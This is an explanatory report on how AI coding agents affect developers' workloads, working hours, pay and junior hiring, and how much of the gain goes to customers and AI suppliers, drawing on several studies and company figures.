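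At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by relying less on human review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

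The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled, so a doubled load didn't mean twice as many hours of careful reading. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, so quality did not obviously collapse, but this measure misses outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

Spending on AI rose much faster than output. The company spent $42 per developer on Claude Code in July 2025 and $856 in April 2026, equivalent to roughly $10,300 a year. Spending per developer therefore rose about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The spending figures exclude Cursor, and developers were moving from Cursor to Claude Code over these months, so total AI spending may have grown somewhat less steeply.

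He and colleagues report nothing about developers' pay. If salaries stayed the same, a developer on $150,000 a year would have earned about $590 per pull request in early 2025 and about $280 in April 2026.

### Did the developers work longer?

He and colleagues had no timesheets, so they inferred working time from when developers opened pull requests, made commits and wrote reviews. They counted activity as off-hours if it was more than five hours from the developer's usual weekday hour in 2024.

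| Average per developer | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active days a month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Active weekend days a month | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Off-hours share of activity | 7% | 11% |
| Pull requests per active day | 1.4 | 2.5 |

They estimate that extra active days account for about a fifth of the gain in output associated with AI. They consider this an upper limit because an "active day" is any day on which a developer left at least one timestamp, and every additional pull request leaves one, so active days can rise even if the developer works no more days. Suppose someone works 20 days a month and has a 70% chance of leaving a timestamp on each, so that the records show 14 active days. If their activity doubles and is spread over the month in the same random way, the chance of leaving no timestamp on a given workday falls from 30% to 9%, and the records show about 18 active days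 with no extra days of work. The actual increase was much smaller, from 14.1 to 15.2 active days.

The measure of workday length has the same problem. After developers adopted AI, the average time between their first and last recorded activity grew by about 40 minutes, from 4.7 hours. But if four events fall at random in an eight-hour day, the first and last are 4.8 hours apart on average, and with six events they are 5.7 hours apart. A 50% increase in activity would therefore add nearly an hour to the measure even if nobody worked longer.

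The off-hours share is harder to dismiss, because it would have stayed at 7% if developers had simply done more during their usual hours. Overnight commits by agents can't be the main reason for the increase, since the researchers found much the same pattern when they left commits out. Some work probably moved into evenings and weekends, although people may have taken time off earlier in the day to compensate.

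Timestamps can also miss work, because reading code and watching an agent leave no record. The estimate of a fifth covers only extra days, so longer days would appear as more pull requests per day. Pull requests per active day rose by almost 80%, but longer days are very unlikely to account for most of that. The data suggest that work spread modestly into people's free time, but do not establish that total hours rose.

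### Longer weeks in other occupations

Time diaries measure working hours more directly. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the American Time Use Survey from 2004 to 2023, in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute intervals. It ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, based on the tasks in each occupation rather than on how much anyone uses AI.

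After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, working time rose more in occupations with more exposure to generative AI. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week in 2023. Over the full 20 years of data, measuring exposure with AI patents, the same move was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. Controlling for permanent differences between occupations reduced this to 1.15 hours.

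The increase of 3.75 hours seems too large to be the effect of ChatGPT alone. If half of the people in the more exposed occupations had started using it for work, and nobody in the less exposed ones had, each user would have had to work an extra 7.5 hours a week. Something else that changed in those occupations between 2022 and 2023 may explain part of the increase.

Jiang and colleagues propose three ways AI could lengthen the working week. One is through productivity. If AI makes an hour of work more valuable, the employer has reason to pay for more hours and the worker has reason to offer them. Working time and hourly wages were higher in occupations where AI mainly complements people's work instead of replacing it.

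AI can also lengthen working hours by giving employers a more accurate picture of how hard people are working, which makes it more worthwhile to reward effort. When remote work spread in 2020, employees whose jobs could be done from home worked longer if their occupation was more exposed to AI monitoring. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 2.2 more hours a week. The self-employed, who have no employer to monitor them, showed no such pattern. Better monitoring also strengthens the ratchet effect, because employers can see how long a task took even if workers don't reveal that they saved time.

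Finally, AI can affect hours through workers' share of the productivity gain. Higher incomes helped shorten working hours after 1870, but AI is less likely to have this effect if employers or customers get most of the gain. Consistent with this, an interquartile rise in how well AI complements an occupation lengthened the working week by 2.9 hours less where employers were under the most pressure to retain staff than it did elsewhere. With a different measure of competition for workers, the difference was only 0.75 hours and of borderline statistical significance.

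The main sample excludes the technology sector because Jiang and colleagues wanted to study industries that use AI rather than invent it. The sample could still include a developer at a bank, but developers at software firms are mostly absent. The data also end before coding agents became widespread, so the study is only indirect evidence about developers today. But the monitoring channel may well apply to them, because commits, pull requests and AI usage logs record their work in unusual detail.

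### Fewer pauses and more tasks at once

Pull requests per day can increase without developers working harder, since the agent may be doing the extra work while the developer takes a break. To find out how developers spend that time, researchers have to observe or ask them.

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying an American technology company with 200 employees. Ye regularly observed people at work and attended meetings, and conducted more than 40 interviews. The employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, "often without being asked to do so".

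In an interview with Laura Counts, Ye describes three ways work became more intense. People took on tasks that someone else would previously have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so they worked during what used to be breaks. They also did several things at once, such as reviewing code while one or more agents ran in the background.

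This suggests that workloads can ratchet up even when no manager sets a target. Ye told Counts that people choose to do the extra work, which often feels exciting at first, but that it then becomes the standard and employees feel pressure to take on still more. People described a sense of momentum while using AI, but some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole.

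Ranganathan and Ye's study covers employees at one company in several kinds of job, not just developers. They described the research while it was still in progress. The study has no comparison group and does not measure total hours. It is good evidence of how more work comes to be packed into each hour, but not of how common this is.

Other studies report some of the same changes among developers. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) asked developers what AI had let them do. About 45% of the responses described familiar work done faster, 37% described work that developers had previously lacked the skills or time to do, and another 12% described new work that AI itself creates, such as directing agents. The added work can make a job more interesting as well as busier. One participant was glad to take on problems that would have been too big for one person.

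Developers can also inherit tasks from colleagues who have left. One participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* had to take over data science work after layoffs that the participant blamed on AI. Others said that checking, correcting and debugging AI output used up the time AI was supposed to save, and one found that reviewing a plausible but faulty feature took longer than writing it from scratch would have taken.

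### Less work, but tiring supervision

Most developers who use coding agents nevertheless say that agents make their work lighter. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 72% said tasks took less mental effort, and 72% said they enjoyed coding more with agents.

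The same people often found supervising the agents hard work. The survey listed ten supervision activities, and 63% of respondents rated at least five of them as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported a lower workload and also rated at least five activities this highly. The most demanding activities were understanding and reviewing code they had not written (59%), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%) and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

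These answers can be consistent. A developer might replace six hours of fairly easy coding with two hours of intense checking, which is less work overall but more tiring per hour. Whether the developer goes home less tired depends on what fills the other four hours. If it is more checking, the day will be harder than before, even though each task has become easier to complete.

In an earlier study, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), developers rated their workload on a standard questionnaire while doing set programming tasks. Code suggestions and a chat assistant each lowered the ratings, although developers reported a higher workload with both together than with suggestions alone. The study shows that a given task feels lighter with AI, but not whether developers' days become lighter, because employers may give them more tasks.

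Afroz and colleagues asked developers about their work as a whole. Of those who used AI frequently, 69% said their workload was manageable, compared with 55% of those who used it less. But 65% of the frequent users felt mentally and physically exhausted from work, compared with 63% of the others. If AI were making developers' jobs much more or much less tiring, one would expect a wider gap in exhaustion between the two groups. However, the comparison is between different people, and those with the most tiring jobs may be the most eager to use AI.

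Not every survey finds a lower workload. *From Gains to Strains* (2025), a study of burnout among developers, cites an industry survey in which 77% of AI users said AI had increased their workload. Wu and colleagues' sample may be unusually positive because it was not random and included only current users of agents, which left out anyone who had given up on agents because they created too much work. The respondents also judged their own workload, and the survey did not measure their hours.

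Developers may supervise less carefully when they have too much to supervise. Half of the respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they sometimes approved code without fully understanding it, because rewriting it would take too long. This was more common among respondents who felt more pressure to keep up with others, and among those who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks. The correlations are weak, at about 0.2, and don't show which causes which, but they fit the rise in approvals without comment at the company with the doubled target.

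A target that counts only pull requests gives developers no credit for this supervision. A developer who spends an afternoon finding a serious mistake in a colleague's code falls further behind than one who approves the code unread. *From Gains to Strains* recommends that teams rotate reviewing duties and include reviewing in their performance measures. Wu and colleagues advise managers to treat supervision as work and leave time for it.

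## What has happened to developers' pay and jobs?

Payroll records show much smaller changes in developers' pay than in their work. The United States has a record number of developers, but young people in occupations exposed to AI have fallen well behind others their age. AI may be one reason, although most of that gap opened before coding agents were widespread.

### Danish workers who used chatbots

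The most direct evidence on pay comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey on the use of AI chatbots at work to payroll records. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the survey in late 2024. They worked in 11 occupations, including software development, accounting, office work and teaching. The payroll records give each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

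Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users in the same occupation if their employer encouraged chatbot use, and 4% more if it didn't. But the users already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Humlum and Vestergaard compare how each group's earnings changed after that date. If a 9% gap before ChatGPT is still 9% two years later, chatbots haven't raised users' pay relative to non-users'.

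The results rule out average effects of more than 2% on earnings or recorded hours. Neither people who used chatbots every day nor those who said they saved more than an hour a day did any better. Rigid pay scales can't be the whole explanation, because most of these workers negotiate their pay every year, and nearly all Danish developers do so at their own firm rather than through a national agreement.

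Among Danish users who saved time, 85% said they spent some of it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. If these answers are accurate, employers got most of the saved time without paying extra for it. In Suh and Oh's Korean survey, by contrast, workers seemed to keep most of the time they saved.

Danish chatbot users who changed occupation after November 2022 had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other Danish employees over the next two years. Moving into better-paid occupations accounts for about three of those points. The difference may not be due to chatbots, because people often change occupation when they find a better-paid job, and the comparison is with all employees, not with people who changed occupation without using chatbots. The link between chatbots and changing occupation was also strongest for IT support and office work, not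 software development.

The study is weaker evidence about developers today. Its data end before most developers had coding agents, and its survey asked about chatbots such as ChatGPT, not coding assistants specifically. Chen and Stratton found that before agents arrived, AI had little effect on how much code firms produced, so there may have been little extra value to share in 2024.

The estimates for individual occupations are also much less precise than the overall average. In an earlier version of the study, these estimates generally ruled out only effects above 6%. Developers who used chatbots reported saving 5.6% of their working hours, so employers could have passed half of that gain on to them without the researchers detecting it.

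### Do workers get only 3% to 7% of the gain?

That earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), estimates that only 3% to 7% of the time workers saved turned into higher earnings. A developer on $150,000 who saves 5.6% of their hours saves time worth $8,400 a year. At 3% to 7%, the developer would get about $250 to $590 of that in higher pay.

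The 3% to 7% estimate rests entirely on what workers reported. Humlum and Vestergaard asked people how much time chatbots saved them and whether chatbots had affected their earnings, then compared the answers. About 97% of users said their earnings hadn't changed. The payroll records were not precise enough to check the estimate, and the researchers advise caution in using it. It does not appear in the main text of the 2026 version.

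Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how much of AI's benefit developers as a group will get, because competition between employers could raise pay both for developers who use AI and for those who don't. If everyone's pay rose by 5% for this reason, a comparison of users with non-users would find no effect.

Humlum and Vestergaard think such market-wide effects were small. Almost no non-users believed that chatbots had changed their earnings, and the 11 occupations' combined share of Danish hours and pay held steady at 20%. But developers were only about 13% of the people in those occupations, so their pay could have risen or fallen noticeably without changing that share much.

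### A record number of developers

The United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, according to Bessen's *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026). That was over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out a little over three years earlier, an increase of about a fifth.

Bessen calculates that the country's software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total software output has grown faster, at about 9.3% a year. Bessen concludes that demand is elastic enough for productivity gains to create jobs.

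The figures are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. Whenever the number of developers rises, total output has to grow faster than output per developer, so the comparison shows only that firms employed more people. Customers may have bought more software because it got cheaper, or they may have wanted more of it anyway, for instance to add AI features to their products. In the second case, a further rise in productivity could still reduce the number of jobs.

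It is also unclear how much of the faster growth in output per developer came from AI, since most of the period from 2022 to 2025 predates agents. Chen and Stratton found no measurable change in firms' headcount after they adopted agents, which is more direct evidence against large job losses so far.

Bessen acknowledges that demand can run out. In the 19th century, machines removed most of the labour from making cloth, yet textile employment grew for decades because cheaper cloth sold so well. By the mid-20th century, people had plenty of clothes, and lower prices no longer increased sales much.

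### Fewer jobs for people in their early twenties

The total number of developer jobs can reach a record even while beginners lose jobs, because beginners are a small share of the total. In October 2022, 5% of Denmark's software developers were aged 22 to 25. If a fifth of that group had lost their jobs, the total would have fallen by only 1%.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks at this age group in American payroll data up to June 2026. The data come from ADP, which runs payroll for other companies, and cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper ranks occupations by how much of their work a language model could affect and divides them into five groups.

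From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on how people use Anthropic's Claude in each occupation, and found that employment of the youngest workers fell further where users more often handed tasks over to Claude than worked on them with it. Collaborative use was not associated with such a fall.

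These figures cover many occupations, including customer service, so the 19% is not an estimate for developers. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues include software development among the occupations where young people's employment has fallen substantially. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

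The size of the gap is uncertain. AI-exposed occupations tend to employ graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar proportions of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. If graduates' jobs are declining for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller figure is the better estimate. But if AI is good at the things people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

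ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm. In a national census survey from 2022 to 2024, the gap was only 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP data. In professional, information and financial services, however, the two gaps were similar, at 21 and 23 points. Many developers work in these industries, so the ADP data are probably a better guide to developers than to young workers in general.

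### Did the firms that adopted AI stop hiring juniors?

If AI is replacing junior staff, the firms that use it most should have cut junior jobs most. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this in Denmark, where employment of young developers also fell. They found that workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce their share of 22- to 25-year-olds any more than other workplaces did.

Across the 11 occupations, the young workers' share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, and the data rule out that this lowered the share at those workplaces by more than about a third of a point. Adoption could therefore explain at most 0.14 points, or roughly a quarter, of the overall decline.

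AI could have reduced junior hiring in ways this comparison misses. A manager who expects AI to do junior work in two years may stop hiring juniors now, even if the firm hasn't adopted AI. Firms that use AI could also take customers from firms that don't, causing those firms to hire fewer people. Humlum and Vestergaard mention both kinds of problem, but they don't have data on what managers expected.

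The timing suggests that coding agents are not the main cause. The American gap had already reached 15% by July 2025, only a few months after agents became available. Before then, AI had barely increased the amount of code that firms produced, so it is unlikely to have replaced a large share of young developers, unless employers were acting on what they expected it to do later. Agents could still explain some of the gap's growth since July 2025.

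Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some evidence that AI has reduced employment among young people in the occupations most exposed to it. Their employment fell by about 19% in the American states where people use Claude most relative to workforce size, and fell least in the states where people use Claude least. But states with heavy AI use may also have more technology firms, which had other reasons to stop hiring.

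### Interest rates, over-hiring, offshoring and taxes

When a firm wants fewer developers, people looking for their first job often suffer most. Suppose a firm has 100 developers, loses 15 a year and wants to add five, so it hires 20. If the economy worsens, so that only five leave and the firm no longer wants to grow, it hires five instead. Hiring is 75% lower, although nobody has been laid off and the firm still has 100 developers.

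Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that both hiring and departures have fallen across the American economy since 2022, for workers of all ages. Low turnover helps explain how job postings for developers could collapse after 2022 while the number of developers reached a record. Postings have since begun to recover. Fortune (2026) reports that software development postings on the job site Indeed in April 2026 were 14% higher than a year earlier, and that more than 47% of them mentioned AI.

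Firms had several reasons other than AI to hire fewer developers. One was the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. Higher rates make projects less worthwhile if they cost money now and pay off later. Suppose a new product costs $1 million to develop and will bring in $1.3 million in five years. At an interest rate of 2%, that income is worth $1.18 million today, so the project is worthwhile. At 7%, it is worth only $930,000, and the firm would earn more by leaving the money in the bank.

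Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that their gap stays almost the same when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept growing after rates had stabilised and started to fall. But their measure of sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on software firms.

Firms may also have hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020, returned to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, and then fell another 17 points. A correction should have stopped at the pre-pandemic level, so overhiring alone does not explain the decline across all occupations. But technology firms hired heavily for longer and may have had more to correct.

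Remote work could also have hurt juniors, because it makes them harder to train and their work easier to send abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in occupations that can't be done from home, which suggests that neither remote work nor offshoring explains all of it. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job postings instead of payroll data and found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring.

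Finally, until 2022, American firms could deduct the cost of developing software from their taxable income in the year they paid it. A tax change that took effect that year made them spread the deduction over several years. The ten-developer firm from the earlier examples has sales of $2.5 million and spends $1.5 million on pay. At a tax rate of 21%, it would owe $210,000 on its $1 million profit under the old rule. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it could deduct only $300,000 of pay in the first year, so it would owe $462,000.

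The firm gets most of this money back later. By the fifth year it deducts a fifth of the pay from each of five years, which again totals $1.5 million. But a young firm with little cash might not be able to wait, and hiring another developer would raise its next tax bill. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for development work done in the United States, and the gap for young workers in exposed occupations has widened since then.

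Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeat their analysis without computer occupations, and again without technology firms, to check whether problems in the technology industry explain their results. The gap hardly changes. This is good evidence that the tax rule and over-hiring by technology firms did not cause the whole gap, since young people in other exposed jobs have fallen behind too. But the test can't show why firms hired fewer young developers, because it leaves them out. AI is still one of several plausible causes for developers, and nobody has yet separated the effects of each.

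### Is pay rising for the developers who remain?

Some reports describe a shrinking group of developers who earn more and more. *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs* (Duprey, 2026), an article for the financial news site 24/7 Wall St., says employers are "paying survivors a fortune". Its main evidence is that pay in AI-exposed occupations has risen by about 46% since the start of 2021, compared with 25% in the least exposed ones.

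The figures come from a report that Indeed's research group, the Hiring Lab, published on 17 September 2026. They cover all the American occupations most exposed to AI, not just software development. They measure the pay advertised to new recruits, which can differ from what existing staff earn, and are not adjusted for inflation.

Indeed's economists estimate a much smaller pay premium for exposed jobs since ChatGPT came out, about 5.7%. Among jobs of the same seniority, it is about 2.4%, or $3,600 on a $150,000 salary. So more than half of the premium comes from employers advertising a larger share of senior jobs. Duprey interprets this as a reward for experience in directing AI, but the figures would look the same if employers had simply stopped advertising junior jobs.

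Senior pay seems to have risen faster in occupations more exposed to AI. Advertised pay for senior jobs grew by 45% in these occupations and 28% in less exposed ones. However, this comparison starts in 2021, so it includes the hiring boom before ChatGPT.

Using ADP payroll records adjusted for inflation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay growth between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in the more exposed jobs. Among new recruits, exposure made no clear difference to young people's starting pay, while older recruits to exposed jobs did modestly better.

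Young developers are a partial exception. After ChatGPT came out, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, though the difference had shrunk by mid-2026. But average pay in the younger group would rise even without better offers if firms mainly stopped hiring the lowest-paid juniors.

Base pay also leaves out bonuses and company stock, which can be a large part of a developer's income. Suppose a developer gets a salary of $180,000 and $60,000 a year in stock. If the employer raises the salary by 3% but halves the stock, total pay falls by about 10%. If the salary stays the same and the share price doubles, total pay rises by 25%. The ADP data would show a 3% raise in the first case and no raise in the second. Developers with a lot of stock could therefore have gained much more from AI than their salaries suggest, or lost out while their salaries rose.

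### What average pay hides when firms stop hiring juniors

Suppose the ten-developer firm has four juniors on $105,000 and six seniors on $180,000. Two of the juniors leave, and instead of replacing them, the firm uses coding agents.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors on $105,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Seniors on $180,000 | 6 | 6 |
| Total pay | $1,500,000 | $1,290,000 |
| Average pay | $150,000 | $161,250 |

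Average pay rises by 7.5%, although nobody has had a raise and the firm spends 14% less on its developers. If consumer prices rise by 3% in the same period, each remaining developer's salary buys about 3% less, while average pay after inflation rises by more than 4%.

The shift toward senior jobs in Indeed's postings is large enough that it could raise average advertised pay even if no employer offered more for the same job. In the most exposed occupations, the entry-level share of postings fell from 29% in 2021 to 10% in 2026, while the senior share rose from 22% to 47%. If entry-level jobs paid $90,000, middle-level jobs $130,000 and senior jobs $180,000 in both years, a simple average of advertised pay would have risen from about $129,000 to $150,000, or by 16%.

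Comparing people at the same level of seniority, or following the same people over time, avoids this problem. But following people who already have developer jobs leaves out anyone who never got one. If a graduate can't get one of the $105,000 junior jobs and takes a $60,000 job in another occupation, they are $45,000 a year worse off, but the developers' average doesn't include their pay.

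## How much of the gain goes to customers and AI suppliers?

Competition can lead software firms to pass part of the gain from coding assistants on to customers through lower prices, and AI suppliers get part of it through their fees. The suppliers' revenue is large and growing fast. There is much less evidence that software has become cheaper.

### When cheaper development lowers prices

Customers benefit most directly when they pay for the development itself. If an agency that used to charge $100,000 for a custom payroll system can now build it for $80,000, its rivals probably can too, and the winning bid will be close to $80,000.

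Subscription software works differently, because an extra subscriber costs the firm almost nothing with or without coding agents. Cheaper development lowers the price only if it increases competition. Suppose three firms sell similar products, and each has 1,000 customers who pay $1,000 a year. If each product costs $1 million a year to develop, the firms just cover their costs. If agents cut the cost of development to $750,000, each firm makes a profit of $250,000. That may attract a fourth firm, and if the four split the customers equally, they all just cover their costs at the old price. Customers then have more choice but save nothing. If the original three instead cut their prices to keep newcomers out, customers could pay as little as $750.

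Customers also have to be willing to switch. If a customer would spend $1,500 on moving data and retraining staff and plans to keep the new product for three years, a rival has to be more than $500 a year cheaper. In Demirer and colleagues' app-store data, new products arrived faster but attracted no more use in total, so established sellers may not feel much pressure yet.

Prices for information technology fell for decades before coding assistants existed, but we lack direct evidence on how agents have affected software prices. Price data could also miss some of the benefit to customers, because a firm can add features and keep its subscription at $1,000. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, finished work rose by about 14% with no significant change in bug reports per developer. Customers may therefore have received more software of similar quality for their money, although the data don't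 show how much they valued it.

### Why a price cut does little for the developers

Suppose the ten-developer firm from the earlier examples has 5,000 customers who each pay $500 a year. Its developers produce 25% more software, and the firm cuts its prices by 20%. Each customer still pays $500 but gets software that would have cost $625 at the old prices, a gain of $125. A developer who uses the product also gains $125, but each developer would have gotten a raise of $52,500 if the developers had received everything left after the AI bill.

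The customers' gain is just as large in total, but each person's share depends on what they buy, not what they produce. A nurse and a developer who spend the same amount on software gain equally from the price cut. If many industries became more productive and cut their prices, these small savings would add up to a large one for every worker, as they did when farming mechanised. Developers whose industry goes first save only on software, and some may also face lower pay.

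Other businesses buy much of the software that firms sell. A bank that pays less for software might keep the saving as profit, so households benefit only if competitors force the bank to cut its fees.

### What limits an AI supplier's fee

If a firm has a good alternative, an AI supplier can't charge it the product's full value. Suppose agent A saves a firm $1,000 worth of a developer's time each month, while agent B saves $900 and costs $100. B would leave the firm $800 better off, so A's supplier can charge at most $200. If switching to B would cost the equivalent of $50 a month, the limit rises to $250. Without any alternative, the limit would be $1,000.

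Competition between models seems strong at present. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research company Sacra, many firms use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively. Firms can also build on Chinese models with openly available weights, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor did for its Composer 2.5 model. Anthropic estimates that its own price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue.

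Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to a period when its models were less impressive than rivals'. If that is right, customers switch when a supplier loses its lead. Kilo's *Org Leaders* reports that the share of its team subscriptions using more than one AI provider rose from 42% to 71% in one quarter, although Kilo sells AI coding tools and argues against relying on one provider.

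Switching coding agents may become harder as firms build their procedures around one. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 expected to price AI* (2026) says Claude Code's place in customers' development systems is Anthropic's main protection from competitors, ahead of the quality of its models. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises firms to resist long contracts for this reason.

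### What firms pay for each developer

Suppliers increasingly charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens sent to the model and $20 per million it produces. Agents use many tokens because they resend much of the same material at every step. At the software company JetBrains, the median call to a coding agent sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. At Opus prices, a call that sends 100,000 tokens and receives 250 costs about 40 cents, so a task with 100 such calls costs about $40. Suppliers discount repeated material, which can make the real bill much lower.

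A lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower price for the same work. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Anthropic's newer models divide the same text into about 30% more tokens. The price per token would have to fall by about 23% to keep the cost of that text unchanged.

Individual subscriptions to Claude still cost between $20 and $200 a month, but companies that pay by usage can spend far more. Gartner analyst Nitish Tyagi estimates that monthly bills per developer are rising from $20 or $100 to $2,000 or even $5,000 (Constantin, 2026, *AI coding costs could top developer salaries by 2028*). The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes two companies where spending on tokens rose about tenfold in six months. At the company that told its engineers to double their pull requests, it rose about 20-fold in nine months, to $856 per developer a month.

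These amounts are large compared with the measured gains. In the earlier example with a 13.7% rise in finished work, the ten-developer firm's sales grew by $34,250 per developer. The table shows how much of that is left after AI bills of different sizes.

| AI bill per developer per month | AI bill per developer per year | Share of the gain | Left for owners and developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1,200 | 4% | $33,050 |
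| $856 | $10,272 | 30% | $23,978 |
| $2,000 | $24,000 | 70% | $10,250 |
| $5,000 | $60,000 | 175% | −$25,750 |

Firms that spend $5,000 a month may gain much more than 13.7%, so the last row doesn't show that they are losing money. They would need to produce 24% more saleable software to break even. Some firms have decided the cost is too high. Forrester reports that some have cut back, and The Pragmatic Engineer describes a company with more than 10,000 staff whose internal coding tool resets to a cheaper model every time a developer starts it.

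### Where the suppliers' money goes

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That figure covers everything Anthropic sells, not just coding assistants. Over the first nine months of the year, 79% of revenue came from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions.

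Figures for revenue from coding alone are harder to find. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest cause of Anthropic's growth and puts Claude Code's annualized revenue at more than $2.5 billion in February 2026. That figure is now old, since Sacra estimates that the whole company's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion by the end of October 2026.

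Most of this revenue is not profit. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, 58% of its revenue, though some of that went on developing models rather than serving customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third because it spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity. A large part of what software firms pay for AI therefore goes to the companies that provide chips and data centres.

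### Could AI cost more than the developer?

In June 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. The forecast assumes that developers will use more tokens, that more suppliers will charge by usage, and that light users will become regular ones. It also assumes that suppliers will raise prices to pay for infrastructure and become profitable. Gartner gives no dollar figure for the salary or the cost, and it sells advice to the firms that would pay these costs.

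For a developer on $150,000, the AI bill would have to reach $12,500 a month, which is 2.5 times the top of the range Tyagi gave and about 6 times the bottom. Recent growth makes that seem possible, but firms will pay it only if they get enough in return. The ten-developer firm would spend $1.5 million a year on AI and would need to sell 60% more software to break even.

The forecast could also come true because firms employ fewer developers. If five developers with $150,000 of AI each could do the work of ten, the firm would still spend $1.5 million on salaries and AI. Half would go to the AI supplier, and the other five developers would lose their jobs.

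Gartner's assumption about prices is the most doubtful, since competition has recently pushed them down. In another forecast, Gartner (2026) expects suppliers' cost of running a very large model to fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030. It doesn't expect them to pass on the whole saving, and it notes that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. Even if suppliers passed on a 90% saving, a task that moved from a chatbot to an agent would cost between half and three times as much as before.

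### Judging engineers by their token use

Some employers have encouraged their developers to use more tokens. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) describes company leaderboards that reward the heaviest users, partly to change the habits of developers who distrust AI. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets, and that executives at Nvidia and Meta said a good engineer should use tokens worth a large share of their salary.

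Agarwal and colleagues tested whether token use is a good measure of output. They followed 404 engineers at JetBrains for five weeks in the summer of 2026, using the company's records of tokens and commits. They compared different weeks for the same engineer, so stable differences between engineers in skill, role and habits don't affect the result. Engineers made about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual. But they chose how much to use the agents, so a target that forced them to double their use might have a different effect.

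Suppose a developer uses $1,000 of tokens a month and makes 40 commits, an average of $25 in tokens per commit. If doubling the tokens causes a 10% increase in commits, the extra $1,000 buys four more, at $250 each. That might still be worthwhile, because each commit already costs about $310 in salary. But a manager who assumed that output rises in proportion to token spending would expect 40 more commits.

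Token use also varied between weeks with about the same number of commits, with the engineer at the 90th percentile using 39 to 240 times as many tokens as the one at the 10th. The total depends on the engineer's habits, how much material the agent reads and which model it uses. When a new model arrived, engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they used it.

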